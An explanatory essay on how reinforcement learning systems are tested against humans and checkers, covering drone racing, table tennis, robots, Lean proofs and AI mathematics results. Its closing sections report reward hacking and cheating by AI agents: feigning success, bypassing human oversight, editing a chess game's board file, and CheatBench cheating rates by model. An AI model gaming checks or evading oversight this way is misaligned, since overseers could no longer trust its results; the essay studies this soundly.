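Engineers fit the correction to the differences between recorded flights and the simulator's predictions. In the example, test flights would reveal the weaker braking, and the policy would learn to brake at 11.1 meters. It would be faster than the cautious policy, but the correction holds only under the conditions of those flights. If a draining battery reduces the braking to 17, the drone needs 11.8 meters and hits the wall again.

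### Swift against three champions

Swift, a drone system from the University of Zurich and Intel, relied on fitted corrections. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its races against three human champions, who each flew by watching video from a camera on their drone.

Swift carried a camera and motion sensors, and a neural network located the race gates in the camera's images. The policy used the resulting estimate of the drone's position and speed to choose its thrust and rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives.

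The researchers first trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They then flew the real drone in a hall where a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. From these flights they fitted corrections for the forces on the drone and the errors in its position estimates, and trained the policy further in the corrected simulator.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
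| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. If Swift and its opponents were equally good, Swift would still win 15 or more of 25 races about 21% of the time, so the evidence that it was faster is stronger than the evidence that it was the better racer.

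Swift and the human pilots also had different advantages. Swift could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel, and it reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for a person. The pilots' video feed had four times as many frames per second as Swift's. They could also often keep racing after a collision, whereas Swift wasn't trained to recover from one.

### The Abu Dhabi races

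Swift's developers had prepared their drone in a hall with tracking equipment. A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned such external positioning systems. The organizers supplied the drones and allowed only one camera and onboard motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology.

The race was two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 meters wide. The Delft drone reached about 100 km/h. A small neural network directly set the power of its motors 500 times a second.

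Bahnam and colleagues relied heavily on domain randomization. For M23, a slow and reliable network that needed about 23 seconds to finish, they varied most of the simulated drone's physical properties by 50%. For M16, the fastest, they varied some by as little as 15%. They also changed the reward, so randomization alone doesn't account for the difference in speed.

The simulator predicted race times well but was less useful for predicting crashes. Every network finished about 90% of its simulated races, even with the physics varied by 30%. In real flights, M23 succeeded in 38 of 43 attempts and the faster M17 in five of seven. The simulator didn't accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images.

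Both of M17's crashes had another cause. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times the force of gravity, and its false readings corrupted the position estimate. The team programmed the drone to replace such readings with predictions from a model of its motion, and the next three flights succeeded.

The Delft drone then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its official times in the first two rounds were 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent recorded a time. The organizers listed no time for either side in the final. The best time any of the three champions recorded in the tournament was 19.71 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster over the course. The knockout wins are weaker evidence, because a single crash can decide a heat.

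The next championship, in January 2026, had a longer final. Minchan Kim, a human world champion, raced against an autonomous drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. DroneDJ (2026) reports that Kim and the drone had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and failed to recover. TII Racing had also set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, according to City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

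The Delft result and Kim's 5–4 win suggest that the best autonomous drones can fly a course faster than human champions but are about even with them over a series of races. Kim's win doesn't show that people are better racers, and since he faced a different system, it doesn't overturn the Delft result.

Their skill is also narrow. Bahnam and colleagues note that their drone locates itself by the gates' rectangular shape, while people adapt to other shapes without training. The drone also couldn't detect other drones. In a race among four autonomous drones, it flew into one it was about to lap and finished third.

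### What a crash costs

Unlike a loss at Go, a drone crash can alter the equipment. The Delft drone's camera sat on a flexible mount, and an impact or repair often shifted the camera's angle. The drone used the camera to work out where it was, so an error of a degree or two mattered.

A crash or repair could move the camera, so the team would then fly the course with one of its safer networks. Software adjusted the assumed camera angle until the predicted outlines of the gates matched the recorded images more closely. This also fits a model to real measurements, but the team had to repeat it whenever the camera moved.

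The drone's long camera cable bent under high thrust and picked up interference from other parts, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted. With 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 meters without a usable image before it hit a gate.

### Table tennis against professionals

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, has eight joints in its arm. Science Japan reports that nine cameras around the table track the ball and that a policy trained by reinforcement learning controls the arm. Gizmodo gives Ace's results for 2025, and Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) those for 2026.

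| Date | Opponents | Ace's results |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Elite players | Won 3 of 5 matches |
| April 2025 | Professionals | Lost both matches |
| December 2025 | Professionals | Won 1 of 2 matches |
| February–April 2026 | Ranked professionals | Beat seven players |

The 2026 matches followed official competition rules. The players Ace beat included Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world in women's singles. The last row counts players beaten, so it isn't a win rate like the others. Still, within a year Ace went from losing to professionals to beating several of them.

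Ace is now very strong by the standard of trained experts, but it would also have to beat the top-ranked players to be superhuman by the standard of the best individual player.

Sony's project page, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, credits Ace with "superhuman perception". This is plausible, because Ace has cameras all around the table, while a person sees it with two eyes from one side. But this advantage makes it harder to tell why Ace wins. Limiting Ace to cameras at a player's head position during a match could show how much of its success depends on the better view.

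### When the rival is another controller

In industry, the relevant comparison is often with an automatic controller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that DeepMind and Google ran at two commercial facilities with Trane Technologies, a maker of building management systems. The aim was to use less energy while keeping the cooling system within its operating limits.

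The system used about 9% less energy than the existing controller at one facility and 13% less at the other. The existing controller followed rules that engineers had written, so the tests support the claim that the new system was more efficient than those rules at these two sites. They don't show that it was superhuman, because the researchers didn't compare it with skilled operators who had the same information and equipment.

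The system had to learn from recorded data, because trying millions of settings on a working building would be slow and might leave people too hot or damage the equipment. The data mostly shows the results of the old controller's choices, so it contains little evidence about settings the controller never used, which a better policy might need.

Conditions in the building also keep changing after training, as the weather varies with the seasons, equipment wears out and people use the rooms differently. If energy use falls from one week to the next, the cause could be cooler weather rather than the controller. A fair test has to account for such differences, whereas two Go programs can start every game from the same empty board.

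### Robots that handle everyday objects

Racing, table tennis and cooling each have one main goal and a fairly fixed setting. A household robot has to handle wet plates, crumpled shirts and cupboards it has never seen. Cloth and liquids are also hard to simulate accurately, and chores like laundry are not competitions, so there is no obvious opponent for self-play.

Many robots therefore learn by imitation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but robots learned both from video alone once they had enough demonstrations. As in Go, though, copying alone gives the learner no direct way to improve on its teacher.

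Google DeepMind announced one of the strongest new systems, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, it controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, while another model kept track of the overall job. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

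Ifeng Technology's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. It's also unclear what counts as one success. If the 96% applies to each part, the robot would fill a container of 20 parts without a mistake only about 44% of the time.

The natural comparison is with an experienced worker filling the same containers, with the same parts and time limit. The test should count both mistakes and finished containers per hour, because a robot slower than a worker might still be useful on a night shift, but one that often stops the line would not be.

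The robot's developers also had time to prepare it for this job. Song (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that Jeff Cardenas, head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said a few weeks of further training had markedly improved its performance. Cardenas said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line.

The same model is much less reliable at some other jobs. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Its predecessor succeeded in 0%, 29% and 0% of attempts, respectively.

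General-purpose language models can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with a head camera and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

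The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 of its attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, and in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. Most adults can do both chores with their own hands almost every time. But the robot's hands may be part of the problem, so it would be fairer to compare the models' skill with that of a person controlling the same simulated robot through its head camera. Good results in simulation would still have to carry over to a real robot.

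These figures may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in its overall ranking, ahead of systems built specifically for robots. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

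## Can mathematics and programming supply a win condition?

Mathematics has no reality gap, because a proof written on a computer is a real proof, whereas a simulated drone only approximates a real one. But for most of its history, mathematics had no automatic way to tell whether an attempted proof was correct. Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, leave out steps they consider obvious, and depend on other experts to notice mistakes, which can take years.

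### A proof as a one-player game

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, supplies the missing win condition. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that a computer checks exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is therefore a verifier, a procedure that checks a finished answer.

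A Lean proof resembles a one-player game. The state consists of the known facts and the goal, which is what remains to be proved. A move is a command, called a tactic, that changes the state as the rules of logic allow. The game ends when no goals remain, and in the simplest version the player gets a reward only then. The table traces a proof that the sum of two even numbers, m and n, is even.

| Known facts | Goal | Move |
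|---|---|---|
| m and n are even | m + n is even | Write m as a + a and n as b + b |
| m = a + a, n = b + b | m + n = c + c for some c | Choose c = a + b |
| m = a + a, n = b + b | m + n = (a + b) + (a + b) | Substitute and rearrange |
| m = a + a, n = b + b | None | The proof is complete (reward 1) |

If the player had chosen c = a on the second move, the goal would be m + n = a + a. This is false unless b is zero, so no legal moves could finish the proof, and the player would have to go back and try something else.

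A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves on any turn, and every game ends. In a proof, a single step such as choosing c can have unlimited options, and an attempt can go on forever without clearly failing. There is also no opponent who improves along with the player, so the practice problems need another source, and they must be neither trivial nor far too hard.

### How AlphaProof practiced

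AlphaProof, a DeepMind system from 2024, learned to play this game with methods based on AlphaZero's. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, according to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

Most mathematics problems are written only in ordinary language, so DeepMind trained another model to translate about a million of them into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or a disproof of each one. Every proof or disproof that Lean accepted became training data. As in AlphaGo Zero, the network and the search then improved each other. Silver and Sutton say that AlphaProof generated another hundred million proofs, a thousand for every human one. Translation errors did little harm, because a mistranslated statement can still be proved or disproved.

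At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) equated the combined result with a silver medal, which was remarkable for a machine at the time but not superhuman. People had translated the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

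Silver and Sutton argue that this kind of training can eventually go further than training on human ratings. If experts score each answer, a system can't learn strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so it accepts valid proofs that experts might find strange.

### Systems that write their own problems

AlphaProof still practiced mostly on problems that people had written. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a method in which one language model both writes and solves programming problems, and a computer checks the answers by running the programs.

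The problems come in three types. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the model may have to work out the output for an input of 5, find an input that gives 11, or reconstruct the program from examples such as 1 → 3 and 5 → 11. Before accepting a problem, the system runs the program to make sure it works, is safe and always gives the same output for the same input.

The model also earns a reward for writing useful problems. If it never solves a problem, or always does, the reward for writing that problem is zero. Otherwise it is

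reward for the problem = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. As the model improves, old problems become too easy to earn much, so it has to write harder ones.

Larger models gained more. On an average of coding and mathematics tests, a model with 3 billion adjustable values gained 5.7 points, one with 7 billion gained 10.2, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. The smallest model's performance leveled off during training, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps.

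Harder problems aren't necessarily better practice. A program with 50 tedious steps is difficult to follow, but a model may learn nothing new from it, and running the program can't show whether it is useful practice. In Go, by contrast, a stronger opponent always tests the skill that matters, because the game stays the same. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, lists "curriculum collapse" and errors in the practice environment among the risks of letting systems generate their own experience. The method also starts from a model already trained on a lot of human writing, so "zero" refers only to the practice problems.

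### Has Lean checked the right theorem?

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

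Mismatches also occur in real work. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a weaker result.

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, could also contain mistakes. In 2026, AI models found several bugs in the kernel and similar checkers, which made people worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being told to try. In response, he wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

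### What machines proved in late 2026

Some of the best-known Lean proofs only confirmed what mathematicians already knew. In September 2026 an Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that it followed a human account from 1995. Translating that account into Lean is a different achievement from discovering a proof.

Benchmarks also use questions with known answers. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4. The best score had been about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.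 Mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a machine had gone beyond human knowledge.

Open problems can supply a win condition in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

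OpenAI followed this on October 26 with a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models had found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day. People had posed the conjecture and worked out its consequences, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls OpenAI's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to study them.

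The same announcement included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "A is true, or B is true, or C is false." Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, which for 50 variables is already more than a quadrillion. The hypothesis said that for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

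2^(K × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for any c. It shrinks slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed that the hypothesis was true and now lose that support.

The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi posed the hypothesis in 1999. Anthropic refuted it independently. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), states that a Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

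### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, in one form, is that a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000, far less than the square root of a trillion, which is a million. Computers can check the estimate for many values of x, but only a proof covers all of them.

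Alpöge contributed much more than the question. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account, in which he describes combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding the work to the right comparable case. He says Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument derives from Stepanov's proof of a related result. Alpöge's timeline starts with a version of Stepanov's idea from OpenAI's October 6 release and ends 41 days later.

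The proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 17 million lines of Lean. The statement it proves was easy to trust because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's exact statement, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker took less than 28 minutes.

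### A comparison with everything mathematicians had learned

To compare a machine with experts on a test, someone has to choose the experts and give them the same questions. A famous open problem makes this step unnecessary. Mathematicians have tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, drawing on everything published up to their time, and none has succeeded. A machine that proved it would do something that accumulated human experience had not yet made possible, which is a much higher standard than beating a sample of experts, or even the best living one.

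The standard is less clear when a machine attempts many problems. OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried, so 372 successes imply more than 3,700 attempts. The solved problems may be the ones that suited the machine, and only a few specialists may have tried and failed to solve some of them. The low average cost is consistent with this explanation, but also with the model being very good at mathematics.

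The Riemann hypothesis avoids this difficulty. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who points out that for decades people had named it as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI, so Anthropic can't be accused of picking it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their predictions.

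Claude also drew on human mathematics, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. The proof builds on mathematicians' earlier work and goes beyond it, as a human proof would have done. Claude and Alpöge also produced it together. According to Anthropic, an earlier request to Claude had produced a lesser result about the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, but no proof of the hypothesis. This hints that Alpöge's guidance mattered, though nobody has tested whether the November Claude model could have found the proof alone.

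A single proof is also weak evidence that a system is reliable. P versus NP, the best-known problem in theoretical computer science, is still open, and people may yet solve problems that machines can't.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof verified by the proof checker Lean earns the same reward whether the theorem is deep or pointless. People judged the Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis worth settling because many other questions depend on them. A system that chose its own theorems would need some measure of their importance besides Lean's reward.

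People also write most of the definitions that mathematicians trust. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogs the basic building blocks of symmetry. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the theorem's statement, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's ability to prove theorems but warn that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

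A correct proof may also explain very little. Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that as a student he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof, but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. The Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, poses the same problem on a far larger scale.

People and AI systems have begun to shorten and explain the proof. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Lean accepts both versions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, aims to make the proof readable, but it still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

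Lean also cannot check whether a paper properly credits earlier researchers. OpenAI's October results included a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This settled half of a famous prize problem. Five outside experts accepted the proof, but objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not given proper credit to the human work behind it.

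Crediting earlier work affects people's reputations, but it is also needed to judge how far a machine went beyond existing knowledge. If most of the difficult ideas came from earlier papers, the machine contributed less than the headline suggests. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster had posted related progress with Alpöge, based on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases.

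### Searching for better algorithms

Programming offers other automatic checks. A computer can run a program on test cases, time it, or measure the quality of its answer. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepMind system that uses such checks to develop better programs. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. The system shows a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model suggests changes. The system then runs and scores each new version and keeps the promising ones for later rounds.

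One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method to two 4-by-4 matrices, each treated as a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods, and the program's score depended on how few multiplications it could achieve.

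The saving compounds because large matrices can be split into smaller ones. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, applying the method at five levels takes 48⁵ multiplications, or about 255 million, compared with 49⁵, or about 282 million. Algebra can confirm that the method works for all matrices, so this check is as exact as Lean's.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), from the company Sakana AI, describes a similar open-source system that found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after trying only about 150 candidate programs.

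For very large matrices, researchers compare multiplication methods by an exponent, ω. The work grows roughly as n^ω, where n is the number of rows. The 2026 figures come from *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

| Method | Exponent | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 2.792 | 6.93 times |
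| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | Below 2.37117 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

AlphaEvolve found a better method for small blocks. Mathematicians had long known methods with lower exponents than AlphaEvolve's, but those methods are useless at practical sizes.

In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for methods built from ordinary arithmetic. Searching for better programs could not have established this, because failing to find a faster method doesn't prove that none exists. Bill Gasarch, who wrote the post, had planned to treat about a month without improvement as a sign that 2.25 might be optimal, and it had not occurred to him that there would be a proof.

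### Why passing tests is weaker than a proof

Suppose a program should sort a list of numbers, and its tests include turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A faulty program that also deletes repeated numbers will pass unless one of the tests contains a repeat. Adding that test fixes this gap but leaves others. A proof can cover all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs to a function that takes two 32-bit integers, while testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

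Measurements of running time are also specific to the hardware and inputs tested. AlphaEvolve made an operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but that figure might not hold for other chips or input sizes.

The new 3-SAT algorithm is a proven improvement that no timing test could ever detect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat the solvers engineers already use. Timing tests are therefore the better guide for an engineer who needs answers today, even though the theorem is true.

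Programmers can prove a program correct when they have an exact description of what it must do. Breitner had one for con-leche, which must never accept a false theorem, but most software has none. Tests for a calendar app can check that a meeting appears on the right day, but not whether people find the app confusing or whether another programmer could maintain the code. For this reason, one newer benchmark, FrontierCode, assesses whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. A system trained only on test results isn't rewarded for making an app clear or its code maintainable, and it may learn to pass the tests by cheating.

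## What goes wrong when a score stands in for the goal?

Software tests provide a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real goal, such as an app that people find easy to use. Usually, the score and progress toward the goal increase together at first, but as the system gets better at raising the score, the score keeps rising while progress toward the goal stalls or reverses.

In Go, the reward is the goal, so a program can earn more reward only by winning more. In the second game of their 2016 match, AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol with a shoulder hit, a move diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to use this move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepMind's David Silver, who recalls that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players now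 consider the move reasonable. If AlphaGo had been maximizing a proxy score instead, an equally strange move might have been a discovery or a way of exploiting a flaw in the score, and nobody could have told which from the score alone.

### Why the highest score can mislead

Suppose each candidate solution has a true value, V, and that measuring it adds an error, E:

score = V + E

Let V and E be independent, and let each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A high score can come from high value, a lucky error or some of each. Because V and E vary equally, each accounts for half of the score on average, so a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. More generally,

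expected true value = score × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error's standard deviation were 2, the same candidate would have an expected value of only 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. With a true win condition there is no error, and a score of 4 means a value of 4.

Errors of this kind make the winner look better than it is, but they don't make further searching harmful. A candidate that scores 6 has an expected value of 3, which is still better than 2.

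Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 also exploits a fault that adds 10 to its score and nothing to its value. The table shows the average result of picking the highest-scoring candidate.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one exploits the fault | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if the fault didn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
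| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 12.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 doubles the winning score but lowers the winner's true value by 40%. A large search will probably select a candidate that scores well because of a fault in the scoring that a small search would probably miss.

Reinforcement learning is a very large search. AlphaGo Zero's longer training run took 29 million games, so an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per game would happen about 29 times. Once a system finds a fault by chance, training may soon lead it to exploit that fault regularly. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt measured this problem in four domains in 2022 and found that stronger optimization could raise the proxy score while worsening performance on the real goal.

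### Rewards earned without doing the job

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drugs that made its character hallucinate, which allowed it to feign success. Presumably the check for success depended on what the character saw rather than on what was really there. In another, an algorithm bypassed human oversight of a physical manipulation task. Dharna and colleagues also mention language models that manipulated a labeling system to make their performance look better.

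They also give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. A person asked to tidy up knows that the owner will want to find those things later, but the robot's reward doesn't account for that.

The collection can't show how common such failures are, because people remember and report the surprising ones. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same process produces both these failures and real discoveries. A developer who blocked every unexpected solution would have blocked AlphaGo's shoulder hit.

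### Winning without playing better

AlphaZero could affect a chess game only by choosing legal moves. A language model working as an agent may also be able to read and change files on the computer that runs the game. The recorded result is then a proxy, because the agent can change it without playing better chess.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. Neither model could beat Stockfish fairly, so cheating was the only way to follow the instructions.

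That excuse doesn't apply to the chess and Go tasks in CheatBench, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety published in September 2026, because they start from favorable positions, 30 in chess and 20 in Go. The opponent is Stockfish or KataGo, but the instructions describe it as another AI model in a tournament meant to evaluate the agent's playing ability. The agent has an hour and may restart the game up to six times. It can also read files that reveal a way to get good moves from the opponent's engine.

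A language model then classifies the record of each game by whether the agent cheated. Trying to get help from the engine or another engine, or to alter the game's files, counts as cheating even if the attempt fails, but looking through the files doesn't.

| Agent | Cheating in chess and Go | Average over ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
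| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |

The other tasks include mathematics, writing and protein design. One of the ten scores measures how far a model shifts its forecasts to please the user, so the average isn't purely a rate of cheating. DeepSeek's results show that an agent's honesty in one kind of task reveals little about its honesty in others.

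The figures also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark's rate in the games rose from 50% to 94% when Phan and colleagues replaced its maker's software with a general-purpose alternative, while Kimi's fell from 31% to 14% in the same comparison.

It's debatable whether all of this is cheating. The instructions never forbid engine help, and they encourage the agent to look around the files. Phan and colleagues reply that a test of playing ability implies that the agent must play on its own, even if the instructions don't say so, just as a job interviewer needn't list every forbidden trick.

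Their own results suggest that unclear instructions explain part of the behavior. They repeated another group's chess test, in which agents were told that it would measure their ability to beat the best chess algorithms. GPT-6 Astra used an available engine in 90% of 20 games. When the instructions instead mentioned playing ability "with other players", its rate fell to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Palisade's models also faced an opponent they couldn't beat, so its figures may overstate how often they would cheat in a winnable game.

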